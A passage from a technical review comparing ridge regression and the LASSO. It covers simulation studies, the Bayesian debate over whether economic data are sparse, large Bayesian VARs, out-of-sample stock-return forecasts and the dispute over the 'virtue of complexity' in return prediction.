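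Despite its name, that new method is not ridge regression either. Its penalty is zero for any model with at most a chosen number of nonzero coefficients, so a heavy penalty pushes it toward the best model of that size instead of toward zero. Park and Stefanski deliberately excluded a target size of zero. The LASSO can reach the zero forecast, which is an advantage at low SNRs, where that forecast is hard to beat. The new method's results also fit the case for shrinkage. With 1,000 predictors and a weak signal, it kept many predictors but gave nearly all of them tiny coefficients. In one example with 50 observations, only 17 coefficients exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. Park and Stefanski describe this as a "ridge-like" model that limits the damage from choosing the wrong predictors.

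In the simulations in Shinkyu (2026), *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, tuned ridge regression beat the LASSO at every ratio of predictors to observations, the opposite of what Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues found. The simulations had 100 observations, between 10 and 4,000 predictors, and 100 repetitions. Generalized cross-validation, which approximates leaving out one observation at a time, chose the ridge penalty, and ten-fold cross-validation chose the LASSO's. The table shows the average squared forecast error. The noise variance is 1, so no forecast can do better than 1 on average, and always forecasting zero gives an error of 11.

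| Predictors | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.118 | 1.121 |
| 50 | 1.367 | 1.789 |
| 200 | 1.364 | 2.417 |
| 1,000 | 1.192 | 2.678 |
| 4,000 | 1.118 | 3.089 |

The signal here is very strong, with a population R-squared of 91%, and completely dense, since all coefficients are equal. Individual predictors are weak when there are many of them, with z falling from about 7 with 10 predictors to 0.025 with 4,000. Shen and Xiu's table does not include this combination of strong overall predictability and no strong predictors.

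The correlation between predictors also helps ridge regression. Every pair has a correlation of about 0.09, which makes the sum of all the predictors the combination that varies most. The coefficients are equal, so the outcome depends on that sum. Ridge regression shrinks high-variance combinations the least, so adding predictors makes the signal easier to estimate and the error falls. The LASSO can keep at most 100 predictors with 100 observations, and its error keeps rising. With 2,000 or more predictors, the ideal ridge penalty was even negative on average, so the best forecast used less shrinkage than the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. Shinkyu's results therefore support ridge regression for dense signals that follow a common factor, but they do not test weak predictability.

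Knight and Bajaj (2026), in *Choosing the Right Regularizer for Applied ML*, ran 134,400 simulations over a grid of seven design factors based on eight machine-learning models in commercial use. They compared ridge regression, the LASSO, the elastic net and least squares refitted on the predictors that the LASSO keeps. The first three forecast almost equally well when there were at least 78 observations per predictor. This is expected because, with that much data, even plain least squares adds only about 1.3% of the noise variance to the forecast error, so a penalty can improve almost nothing.

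Their most striking contrast is in selecting predictors rather than forecasting. When predictors were highly correlated and the SNR was low, the LASSO kept only 18% of the useful predictors, while the elastic net kept 93%. They advise against the LASSO in small samples with highly correlated predictors. But this measure, known as recall, ignores how many useless predictors a method keeps, so a method that drops nothing scores 100%. The LASSO also scores badly when it keeps only one of several near-duplicate predictors, even if its forecast suffers little.

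The next table sets the designs side by side, without Knight and Bajaj's much larger grid.

| Study | Observations | Predictors | Useful predictors | Population R-squared | How the penalty was set | Ridge against LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | 50–500 | 10–1,000 | 5 or 10 | 5–86% | Validation sample | Ridge absent |
| Mazumder and colleagues | 40 | 60 | 5 | 33% | Smallest true error | Ridge ahead |
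| Ghosh and colleagues | 500 | 500 or 1,000 | 12–68 | Varied through z | Smallest true error | Ridge ahead at low z, LASSO at high z |
| Shen and Xiu | 500 | 300 | About 60 or 240 | 5% or 50% | Cross-validation | Ridge ahead at 5%, LASSO at 50% |
| Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues | 100–300 | 500–4,000 | 10–40 | 20–94% | Cross-validation | Close at 20%, LASSO often well ahead above that |
| Park and Stefanski | 50–500 | 10–1,000 | 5 or 10 | 5–86% | Cross-validation | Ridge absent |
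| Shinkyu | 100 | 10–4,000 | All | 91% | Cross-validation | Ridge ahead |

Sorted by z and by density, the results for uncorrelated predictors mostly agree with one another and with the one-coefficient arithmetic.

### How the design decides the winner

Some disagreements come from tuning. In the 2016 simulations, forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time, forecast much worse than best subset selection. Hastie and colleagues found the two nearly equal. They traced the difference to the earlier study, which used the Akaike information criterion, a formula that penalises model size, to choose the number of steps but used validation data to tune best subset selection.

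*A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (Sarwar, Sauk and Sahinidis, 2020) examines a similar disagreement between the published version of Hastie and colleagues' study and a paper by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, which rated the LASSO much lower. In many of the second paper's simulations, every method had to keep exactly the true number of predictors, which a forecaster would not know, and the LASSO missed many useful ones. When cross-validation chose the number instead, the LASSO found more of the useful predictors than any other method, but it also kept the largest share of useless ones.

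One of the two papers used up to 1,000 predictors and judged the methods mainly by the variance they explained, while the other used up to 20,000 and gave equal weight to avoiding useless predictors. Sarwar and colleagues point out that the results were comparable when the ratios between observations, predictors and useful predictors were the same.

The subtitle of *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that questionable research practices allow "spurious claims of superiority of any method". A researcher can produce such a claim with accurate numbers by trying several designs and reporting only the favourable ones. Even an honest summary can mislead if it counts how often each method wins, because the count depends on which scenarios were simulated. Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the LASSO forecasts competitively in most scenarios, but ridge regression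 would probably have won more often had they simulated R-squared values of 1% to 5% with hundreds of useful predictors.

Repeating a simulation more times makes its results more precise but not more realistic. Shen and Xiu took their sample size and number of predictors from one of their economic data sets, and Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues took the predictors themselves from cancer patients. Both groups still had to invent the coefficients, which determine how the methods rank. They also assumed that the relation between predictors and outcome is linear and the same in new data, which makes every method look better than it would in a changing economy.

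In Shen and Xiu's simulations at an R-squared of 5%, ridge regression's median result was −0.50 when a fifth of the coefficients were nonzero and −0.54 when four fifths were, while the LASSO's median was zero in both cases. A forecaster who saw ridge regression beat the LASSO on data like these could infer that the individual predictors were probably weak, but almost nothing about how many of them mattered.

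## Are real economic data sparse? Bayesian estimates and their critics

Researchers don't know how many predictors matter in real data, as they do in a simulation they design. When signals are weak, the ranking of ridge regression and the LASSO gives little indication of the number. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, therefore tried to estimate the share of useful predictors directly, using six data sets that economists had already studied heavily. The debate that followed took its name from the paper's subtitle.

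### Letting selection and shrinkage compete

The method uses a spike-and-slab prior. Each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike) and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ² (the slab). The inclusion probability q measures sparsity. Few predictors matter when q is near 0, and all of them matter when q is 1, which makes the model a Bayesian ridge regression. The parameter γ sets the typical size of the nonzero coefficients. A useful predictor has an average z² of nγ², so a small γ means heavy shrinkage.

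Both parameters are unknown, so both need priors. Giannone and colleagues treat every q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For γ they work through the R-squared that the model implies,

R² = qpγ² / (qpγ² + 1),

and treat every value of that as equally likely too. This is the familiar SNR/(1 + SNR), with an SNR of qpγ², and it means the same thing for 16 predictors as for 284. For any given R-squared, doubling q halves γ², so the prior leaves open whether a forecaster should control overfitting by dropping predictors or by shrinking them.

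An algorithm then draws many combinations of q, γ, included predictors and coefficients, each in proportion to its posterior probability. A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the share of draws that include it. Because the prior on q is flat, the posterior for the number of included predictors is highest for the model sizes that best predicted each observation from the ones before it.

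*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains that a comparison of sparse and dense models is fair only if the model can shrink coefficients. Without shrinkage, the model could only drop a predictor or estimate its coefficient freely. It would then keep very few predictors, even if all of them mattered, because unshrunk estimates of weak coefficients forecast badly.

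Giannone and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets for each design, with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 were useful. When the R-squared was 25% or 50%, the most probable q was usually close to the truth, even when the coefficients and errors did not follow the distributions that the model assumes. At an R-squared of 5%, the estimates of q clustered at zero. The flat prior on R-squared probably contributes to this, because a model with a sizeable q puts most of its prior probability on strong signals that the data contradict, whereas a model with q near zero can leave the predictors out. When predictability is low, the method is therefore more likely to overstate sparsity than to understate it.

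### The six data sets

| Data set | Outcome | n | p | Posterior for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 659 | 130 | Peaks at about 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 90 | 60 | Peaks at 1 |
| Finance 1 | Annual return on US shares above Treasury bills | 68 | 16 | Peaks at 1 but is almost flat |
| Finance 2 | Monthly returns of individual US stocks | About 1.4 million | 144 | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
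| Micro 1 | Murder rates in US states | 576 | 284 | Concentrated near 0 |
| Micro 2 | Court rulings against government seizure of property | 312 | 138 | Peaks near 1 |

Only Micro 1 looks sparse. It was originally used to estimate the effect of legal abortion on crime, so the model always includes the abortion rate, and the 284 candidates are control variables. The square of income per person appears in 65% of the draws, the next most frequent control in about 10%, and the rest much more rarely.

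In the other five data sets, no predictor is systematically left out. This is expected where q peaks near 1, but it also holds in Macro 1, where the best models contain about 30 of the 130 predictors. There the posterior spreads its weight over many different models of about that size, so no predictor has an inclusion probability near zero. Many of the 130 series carry similar information, so one can replace another with little effect on the forecast. Giannone and colleagues conclude that the data identify the size of the model and the amount of shrinkage much better than they identify the predictors.

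When the economists re-estimated the model with q forced to be very small, many more predictors dropped out in all six data sets, and clearer patterns appeared. A researcher who starts from the belief that few predictors matter will therefore find a short list, whether or not the data support one. Models with at most five or ten predictors generally forecast worse, except in Micro 1.

The estimates have changed somewhat. The 2018 post describes a q below 1 for the court rulings in Micro 2, but the 2021 paper finds that this data set favours the full set of predictors.

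### Sensitivity to the slab

The estimate of q depends on the normal slab, which is an assumption about the size of the nonzero coefficients. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-estimated the model on all six data sets except Finance 2. They found that many "included" predictors had coefficients close to zero. In Finance 1, two of these predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, although their estimated coefficients were tiny and about equally likely to be positive or negative.

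Fava and Lopes then added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The model mostly excluded them in Micro 1 (inclusion probabilities of 2% and 4%), Macro 1 (12% and 21%) and Micro 2 (20% and 19%). The inclusion probabilities were higher in Macro 2 (about 55% for both) and Finance 1 (71% and 48%). They drew only one pair of random columns per data set, so the exact percentages could change with another draw.

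A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a predictor is uncorrelated with the others and its estimate lies x standard errors from zero. Write v = nγ² for the variance of z among useful predictors. The data then multiply the odds that the predictor belongs in the model by

(1 + v)^(−1/2) × exp(x²v / (2(1 + v))).

If useful predictors typically have a z of 4, then v is 16, and an estimate of exactly zero cuts a predictor's inclusion odds to about a quarter of their previous value. If they typically have a z of 0.5, then v is 0.25, and the same estimate lowers the odds by only a tenth. When the estimated useful coefficients are tiny, the model can therefore exclude hardly any predictors. High inclusion probabilities for random columns show that q loses much of its meaning when γ is small, because a tiny coefficient and a zero coefficient give almost the same forecast. They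 do not prove that q is too high on average.

Fava and Lopes also replaced the normal slab with a Student-t distribution, which allows occasional large coefficients. With four degrees of freedom, the heaviest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors in Macro 1 had inclusion probabilities above 50%. In Micro 2 the number fell from 106 to 30, out of 138. In Macro 2 and Finance 1 the inclusion probabilities fell for all predictors, but mostly the same predictors ranked highest. Micro 1 still had a single dominant predictor.

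However, counting the predictors with inclusion probabilities above 50% does not measure sparsity well. Most predictors in Macro 1 were already below 50% with the normal slab. If a hundred predictors each have an inclusion probability of 20%, we should expect about 20 of them to be useful, even though we cannot tell which ones from the data.

Giannone and colleagues concede that their method may do badly if a normal distribution describes the nonzero coefficients poorly. They tried a slab that mixes a wide and a narrow normal distribution, which also allows for a few large coefficients, and report similar results. They also make a more modest claim, that some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse posteriors. Fava and Lopes do not dispute this, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. They object only to treating the spike-and-slab estimates as proof that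 sparsity is absent.

Fava and Lopes also simulated data with the dimensions of Finance 1, with 68 observations and 16 predictors, three of them useful. The model found the right three when the noise was low. At a population R-squared of about 28%, it included two useless predictors more than half the time. They infer that the prior is biased toward keeping too many predictors. This test used one simulated sample, with the same random draws at every noise level, so it shows that 68 observations can mislead the model, but not what happens on average.

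### Many series, many factors

The same question arises in vector autoregressions, which macroeconomists use to forecast each of several series from recent values of all of them. With 21 series and five lags, each equation has 105 lag coefficients. The traditional remedy is the Minnesota prior, a normal prior centred on zero or another fixed value, with a smaller variance for other series' lags and for distant lags. It works like a ridge regression with several preset penalties. Newer "global-local" priors, such as the horseshoe, multiply a common shrinkage factor by a separate factor for each coefficient, so most coefficients can be near zero while a few stay large.

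Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, tested three global-local priors against two established ones. The newer priors did not systematically improve the forecasts, and a Minnesota prior with shrinkage estimated from the data remained a solid choice. They suggest from this ranking that macroeconomic data may be dense, but sparse, weak coefficients could produce the same ranking.

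Gruber and Kastner (2025), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, measured how sparse each prior is before estimation, using an index that equals 0 when all coefficients have the same absolute size and 1 when only one differs from zero. For 1,000 coefficients, the Minnesota prior scores 0.21 and the horseshoe 0.89. The ranking was similar after estimation on 21 quarterly US series. The coefficients on other series' lags scored about 0.6 under the Minnesota priors and mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 under global-local priors such as the horseshoe. The same data thus look denser or sparser depending on the prior, and Gruber and Kastner warn against drawing conclusions about sparsity mainly from posterior estimates.

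They judged the priors by their forecasts instead, starting with data up to 1979 and adding one quarter at a time until early 2020. The standard horseshoe did worse than the Minnesota prior. A modified horseshoe, with separate shrinkage for each lag and for a series' own past, did best. It was fairly dense for a series' own lags and sparse for the lags of other series, a difference that a single number for the whole model would have hidden. The best prior also varied across series and over time.

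Their simulations used 20 series. The modified horseshoe did better when 10% of the coefficients on other series were nonzero, and a Minnesota prior did slightly better when 80% were nonzero and there were at least 100 observations. However, the nonzero coefficients averaged 0.3 in the sparse design and 0.01 in the dense one, so strength and sparsity changed together, as in Tibshirani's original comparison.

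Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether economic data are sparse. In the simulations of *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025), the horseshoe prior estimated the coefficients most accurately. Ridge regression often gave competitive point forecasts but understated its uncertainty. A method can therefore forecast well without recovering the pattern of the coefficients.

Two 2026 papers on asset pricing reach opposite conclusions about sparsity. Both estimate a stochastic discount factor, a combination of risk factors meant to explain why some assets earn higher average returns than others. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) uses a prior inclusion probability for each factor and finds strong support for a dense combination. Imposing sparsity made the results worse, though still better than those of rival models. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), the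 dense combination did better when there were few candidate factors, but the sparse one improved as the list grew. With the longest list, the sparse combination had a slightly higher annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its volatility), at 3.59 against 3.53.

This dependence is general, because sparsity is defined relative to a particular list of predictors. Giannone and colleagues describe an outcome that depends only on the first principal component, the weighted sum of the predictors that varies most. The forecast is sparse if the list consists of principal components, and dense if it consists of the original predictors. They study the original predictors because economists usually claim sparsity for those. Shen and Xiu cite related work by Kolesár and colleagues on how sparsity-based estimates change with normalisations that do not affect least squares.

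### Does a win for ridge regression show that the truth is dense?

Shen and Xiu analysed updated versions of five of the same data sets, together with a larger set of stock returns. Ridge regression forecast better than the LASSO in most of them, as one would expect if the data were dense. Shen and Xiu offer another explanation, consistent with their theory and simulations, which is that the LASSO forecasts poorly when predictors are weak, even if most coefficients are zero. Better forecasts from ridge regression are therefore evidence against a model with a few strong predictors, but not evidence that most predictors matter.

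The argument applies fully to anyone who infers density from a comparison of forecasts. It applies less directly to the spike-and-slab estimates, which come from the likelihood of the data under different values of q, not from a comparison of ridge regression and the LASSO. In Giannone and colleagues' simulations, weak signals pushed the estimated q toward zero, so weakness alone does not readily explain why the posteriors for Macro 2 and Micro 2 peak near 1. Correlated predictors or a poorly chosen slab are more plausible sources of error. Giannone and colleagues show in an appendix that when a few useful predictors correlate strongly with many useless ones, the posterior can favor a dense model even though the true model is sparse.

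Weak predictability matters most in Micro 1, the one data set that looked sparse. An earlier LASSO analysis of these data selected no control variables. Shen and Xiu found that ridge regression forecast very slightly better than their benchmark and the LASSO slightly worse. They conclude that the controls are probably individually weak, and that the data do not show whether few or many of them matter. The simulations of Giannone and colleagues support this caution, since at an R-squared of 5% their method tended to report sparsity whatever the true share of relevant predictors. The posterior for Micro 1 could therefore come from either a sparse model or a dense one with very weak effects.

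The two papers agree that economists should not rely on sparse models by default, but they differ over what the LASSO's failures imply about the economy. Shen and Xiu make the weaker claim, which is easier to defend.

### Telling weak and sparse from dense

In this version of the running example, there are 500 observations, 300 exactly uncorrelated predictors and a population R-squared of 5%. In the dense case, all 300 coefficients come from one normal distribution. In the sparse case, 60 come from a wider normal distribution and the other 240 are zero. Ridge regression has the same expected error in both cases because total strength is the same.

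The least-squares estimates barely differ either. On average, 1.2 of the 300 estimates lie more than three standard errors from zero in the dense case and 1.4 in the sparse case, a difference too small to tell the two cases apart in a single sample.

The difference is in the fourth powers of the estimates. With each estimate measured in standard errors, the average square is 1 + A in both cases, where A is the mean squared strength from the earlier sections. The average fourth power exceeds the value for a normal distribution with the same variance by

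3A²(p/k − 1),

where k is the number of useful predictors. This excess is zero in the dense case and about 0.09 in the sparse case. With 300 estimates, its sampling error is about √(24/300), or 0.28, which is three times the gap. When signals are this weak, the fourth power carries nearly all the information that distinguishes the cases, so a more sophisticated test, including a Bayesian one, would not do much better.

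Stronger concentration makes the task easier. If only six of the 300 predictors were useful, each would have a typical z of about 2, and the excess would average 1.1, about four times its sampling error. A larger R-squared helps even more, because the excess grows with the square of A. This is consistent with the success of the spike-and-slab model at an R-squared of 25% or 50%. The task is hard when there are enough useful predictors to keep each one weak.

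More observations would also separate the two cases. The gap would reach twice its sampling error at about 1,600 observations. With 5,000, a useful predictor would have a typical z of 2.1 in the sparse case and 0.94 in the dense case. About two estimates would lie more than five standard errors from zero in the sparse case, compared with 0.1 in the dense case. As the sample grew, the LASSO would eventually overtake ridge regression in the sparse case but never in the dense case, because ridge regression is the best possible method when all the coefficients come from one normal distribution.

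Economic data rarely allow this. The evidence depends on the number of predictors as well as the number of observations, because each predictor supplies only one estimate. With the 16 predictors of Finance 1, the sampling error of the fourth-power excess is about 1.2, which helps explain why the posterior for q hardly moves from its flat prior. Correlation adds to the problem, because a useless predictor that moves with a useful one will also have a large estimate when estimated alone. Finance 2 has 1.4 million observations, but they cover only 624 months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together. Macro 2 has 90 countries, and few remain to add. For a monthly series, going from 500 observations to 1,600 takes about 90 years, over which the coefficients themselves would probably change.

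## Out-of-sample evidence from stock returns

Researchers can compare ridge and LASSO forecasts without knowing how many predictors matter. They fit each method to past data, forecast the next period and compare the errors. Stock returns are a natural test of weak signals because most of their variation comes from news that nobody could have forecast.

Shen and Xiu compared methods on two sets of US returns, the yearly return of the whole market and the monthly returns of individual stocks. The table shows the out-of-sample R-squared of seven methods. For the market, the benchmark forecast is the average return in the training data, and for individual stocks it is zero.

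| Method | Market, yearly | Individual stocks, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.80% | 0.19% |
| LASSO | −12.19% | 0.10% |
| Least squares | −81.08% | −1.25% |
| Random forest | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| Boosted trees | −14.21% | −0.30% |
| Neural network, squared penalty | 1.41% | 0.26% |
| Neural network, absolute-value penalty | −10.31% | 0.14% |

### Fifty-seven forecasts of the market

The yearly data run from 1948 to 2021 and contain 16 predictors, including the dividend-price ratio and a measure of how much equity companies issue. Shen and Xiu trained each method on the 17 years to 1964 and forecast 1965, then added one year to the training data at a time. This gave 57 forecasts, the last based on 73 years of data.

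The earliest forecasts dominate the least-squares result because their training sets are so small. With 17 observations, an intercept and 16 coefficients fit the data perfectly. If the years were independent draws from a normal distribution, least squares with n training observations would add about 16/(n − 18) times the noise variance to the expected squared error. The multiple would be 16 for the 1967 forecast but only 0.29 for the 2021 forecast, and the expected error would be infinite for 1965 and 1966. The first ten forecasts from 1967 onwards would account for nearly two thirds of this added error from 1967 to 2021.

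The LASSO can forecast the average return, so it need not perform this badly. But Shen and Xiu set its penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, and with 17 observations each held-out fold contains only one or two years. Many of the predictors also change slowly. A short training set may cover only a narrow range of the dividend-price ratio, for example, and a later value outside that range can produce an extreme forecast. Over the 57 years, the LASSO's loss totals about seven times the squared error of an average year. A single forecast 2.6 standard deviations from the historical average could cause a loss of that size. The total does not show whether extreme forecasts caused the loss, or in which years they occurred.

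Ridge regression's gain is even easier to produce by chance, because it totals less than half of the squared error in an average year. A single year would account for the whole gain if the market return was 2.5 standard deviations below its average and ridge regression's forecast was a tenth of a standard deviation below the benchmark's.

If ridge regression's forecasts are well calibrated, their 0.80% gain over 57 years has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A gain of that size would need about 2,000 years of returns to be two standard errors above zero. The LASSO's loss of 12.19% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Only the failure of least squares is clearly too large to be due to chance.

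The other methods show the same pattern. The random forest and the neural network with a squared penalty, which use nearly all the predictors, beat the average. The boosted trees and the neural network with an absolute-value penalty did much worse. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because all the methods were tested on the same 57 returns.

Earlier research on these predictors is also divided. Welch and Goyal, who compiled the data, found consistently negative out-of-sample results, while several later studies found gains large enough to make simple market timing profitable. The yearly comparison supports the claim that the LASSO is risky in samples of a few dozen observations, but it provides almost no evidence on whether ridge regression can forecast the market.

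### Individual stocks

The monthly data cover March 1957 to December 2021, with more than 6,200 stocks in an average month and 920 predictors. Shen and Xiu trained on data up to 1986, forecast 1987, and extended the training set one year at a time. Because the data set is so large, they chose penalties by two-fold cross-validation from a narrow range of values.

Ridge regression reached an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.19%, nearly twice the LASSO's 0.10%. If the test period's roughly 2.6 million stock-months were independent, the standard error of ridge regression's gain would be about 0.005 percentage points. Stocks rise and fall together, so the true standard error is larger.

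A gain this small can still be valuable to an investor. An R-squared of 0.19% means that well-calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation about 4.4% as large as that of returns. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, the standard deviation of the forecasts is about 0.65 percentage points. The tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts would then outperform the tenth with the lowest by about 2.3 points a month on average. Much of the noise in individual stocks cancels out in a portfolio of several hundred.

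Shen and Xiu tested such a strategy over 35 years, buying the top tenth of stocks and selling short the bottom tenth, with equal amounts in each stock. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.64 using forecasts from ridge regression, 2.13 using the neural network with a squared penalty, and 1.55 using the network with an absolute-value penalty. They give no Sharpe ratio for the LASSO. The standard error for a Sharpe ratio of this size over that period is about 0.18, so the gap between 1.64 and 1.55 means little.

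Equal weighting also inflates these ratios, because it puts as much money in tiny, rarely traded stocks as in large ones. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) report that a similar strategy based on a neural network had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 with equal weights and 1.35 with stocks weighted by market value.

### Why the LASSO beats zero here

In Shen and Xiu's theory, the LASSO cannot beat the zero forecast when every useful predictor is weak. The theory requires the number of predictors to grow at least in proportion to the number of observations. The stock data do not meet this condition, since the panel has well over a thousand stock-months per predictor.

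Stocks move together, so the panel contains less information than its size suggests, and the least-squares result gives a rough estimate of how much less. With a million independent observations, estimating 920 coefficients by least squares would add error of less than 0.1% of the noise variance. In fact, least squares did 1.25% worse than a forecast of zero. If sampling error caused all of that loss, the panel is equivalent to about 47,000 independent observations, and ridge regression's out-of-sample R-squared of 0.19% implies a population R-squared of about 0.7%. The mean squared strength per predictor, A, is then about 0.36, which is low but not close to zero, the limit that the theory describes.

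By the one-coefficient arithmetic, both methods can beat zero at this strength. If all 920 predictors shared the signal equally, the ideally tuned LASSO would achieve about a sixth of ridge regression's gain. If a quarter of them carried it, each with a z of 1.2, the LASSO would achieve about half, close to the observed ratio of 0.10/0.19. A moderately uneven signal can therefore explain the result without any very strong predictor. The estimate is rough because the predictors are correlated and changes in the market over time also hurt least squares.

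Other evidence suggests that the signal is uneven. Gu and colleagues found that all their methods ranked much the same predictors highest: recent price trends, then liquidity, then volatility. The 920 predictors also overlap heavily, so the LASSO loses little by dropping a near-duplicate. In Gu and colleagues' design, which Shen and Xiu built on, 846 of the predictors are 94 stock characteristics and the products of each characteristic with eight economy-wide variables. The other 74 are industry indicators.

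The zero benchmark may also have raised the R-squared. The average stock earns more than Treasury bills, so a forecast of zero excess return is too low on average. If the average excess return is 0.8% a month and the standard deviation is 16%, a forecaster who always predicts 0.8% has an R-squared of 0.25% against zero without using any predictors. If the fitted models include an intercept, part of a positive R-squared in this test may come from the intercept alone. This would affect both ridge regression and the LASSO, so the difference between their R-squareds is more informative than the level of either.

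### Characteristics or principal components

Gu and colleagues studied nearly 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016. They did not test ridge regression on its own in their main comparison of linear methods, but their results show how much the form of shrinkage matters.

| Linear method | Predictors | Monthly out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3 | 0.16% |
| Least squares | More than 900 | Far below zero |
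| Elastic net | More than 900 | 0.11% |
| Principal components regression | More than 900 | 0.26% |
| Partial least squares | More than 900 | 0.27% |

The elastic net did about as well as the LASSO did in Shen and Xiu's test, but worse than least squares with only three predictors: company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum (the stock's recent performance). The three-predictor model has an unfair advantage, because earlier researchers chose those predictors partly by looking at the same decades of returns.

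The two best linear methods combine the predictors before estimating coefficients. Principal components regression applies least squares to the first few principal components, and partial least squares uses weighted sums that also move with the outcome. Ridge regression is a milder form of principal components regression that shrinks the low-variance components most. The ranking suggests that the forecastable part of returns lies mainly in common movements of many characteristics, which methods that pick individual characteristics capture poorly.

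Kozak, Nagel and Santosh came to a similar view in *Shrinking the Cross-Section* (2020). They estimated a stochastic discount factor with a prior that shrinks the contributions of low-variance principal components most. A few characteristics could not adequately explain average returns, but a few principal components did well. LASSO could therefore work on the components even though it fails on the characteristics.

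In *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns* (2019), Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye used the LASSO to forecast each stock's return over the next minute from the recent returns of all the other stocks. This improved both the out-of-sample fit and the Sharpe ratio of trades based on the forecasts. The useful predictors were few and short-lived, and were often stocks with news about their underlying business. This setting resembles the strong and sparse case described earlier, which favours the LASSO, and differs from one where a slow-moving characteristic has a small effect on thousands of stocks.

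Implementation can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Gu and colleagues report R-squared values between 0.33% and 0.40% for trees and neural networks, whereas Shen and Xiu, with similar data and a slightly later end date, report 0.10% for the random forest and −0.30% for boosted trees. Xiu co-wrote both papers. The two papers' results differ by more than the 0.09 points between ridge regression and the LASSO, so that gap could also depend on tuning choices such as the narrow range of penalties.

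### Ridge regression with thousands of random features

A separate dispute concerns ridge regression alone. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that models with more parameters than observations forecast the US market better than small ones, which "severely understate return predictability". They started with 15 predictors, mostly compiled by Welch and Goyal, and generated up to 12,000 "random Fourier features", each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the 15. They then used ridge regression to forecast the next month's return, with training windows as short as 12 months. Investing in the market in proportion to the forecast performed well out of sample, and better as the number of features grew.

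The result is surprising because the features contain no information beyond the original 15 predictors, and 12 monthly returns are very little data to learn from. Even ridgeless regression performed well, although it does worse than the zero forecast in Shen and Xiu's theory of weak signals.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the success without any learning. When p exceeds n, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the n past returns in the training window. The weights depend only on the predictors, and a past month usually gets more weight the more its predictors resemble the current month's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

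exp(−γ²d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 original predictors and γ is a constant, which Kelly and colleagues set to 2.

Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore close to a weighted average of recent returns, with more weight on the latest, and trading on it is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, the distances between months grow and the weights on past returns shrink, so the strategy also invests less in turbulent times. Neither feature depends on whether momentum or volatility timing was profitable in the training data.

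Nagel first tested this explanation by building a simple rival strategy by hand. It weights the past 12 returns by 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. The t-statistic of the abnormal return, the part that exposure to the market does not explain, was 2.4 for the strategy with 12,000 features and 3.7 for the rival. When Nagel controlled for the rival as well as the market, the original strategy's t-statistic fell to 0.9. Both strategies made nearly all their gains before 1980.

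Nagel then altered the returns so that gains tended to reverse instead of continuing. A method that learned from the data would have switched to betting on reversals, but the random-feature regression kept following momentum and lost money. Nagel also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that had the same persistence and changing volatility but lacked most of the predictive content. The strategy earned almost the same abnormal returns as with the original predictors.

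Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Each set of random weights gives slightly different forecasts, and the study calculated the performance of 1,000 sets separately and averaged the results. By Nagel's account, Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned these averages. Buncic found in 2025 that the benefit of adding features disappears if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that an average of many small random models is itself a complex model. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that measurement error in the predictors limits the gain from complexity. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, derived lower limits on the sample size needed for reliable learning and concluded, as Nagel summarises it, that samples as short as those in the original study are too small for learning complex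 relationships.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply that the criticisms have "little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original work. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method shrinks. They add new theory and tests, including ones that combine many models.

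### A missing signal or a weak one

The most recent criticism also centres on the difference between nominal and effective complexity. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures effective complexity by the effective degrees of freedom, which for ridge regression fall from the number of parameters toward one as the penalty grows. A model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty predicts roughly the average return, so it is simpler than an unpenalised regression on 15 predictors.

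One study compared ridgeless regression with ridge regression under a very heavy penalty, using training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The error of ridgeless regression rose steeply as the number of features approached the number of observations, then fell as more features were added. Ridge regression had a lower error at every number of features, and its forecasts were almost identical to the historical average. No version of the model beat that average in the study's tests.

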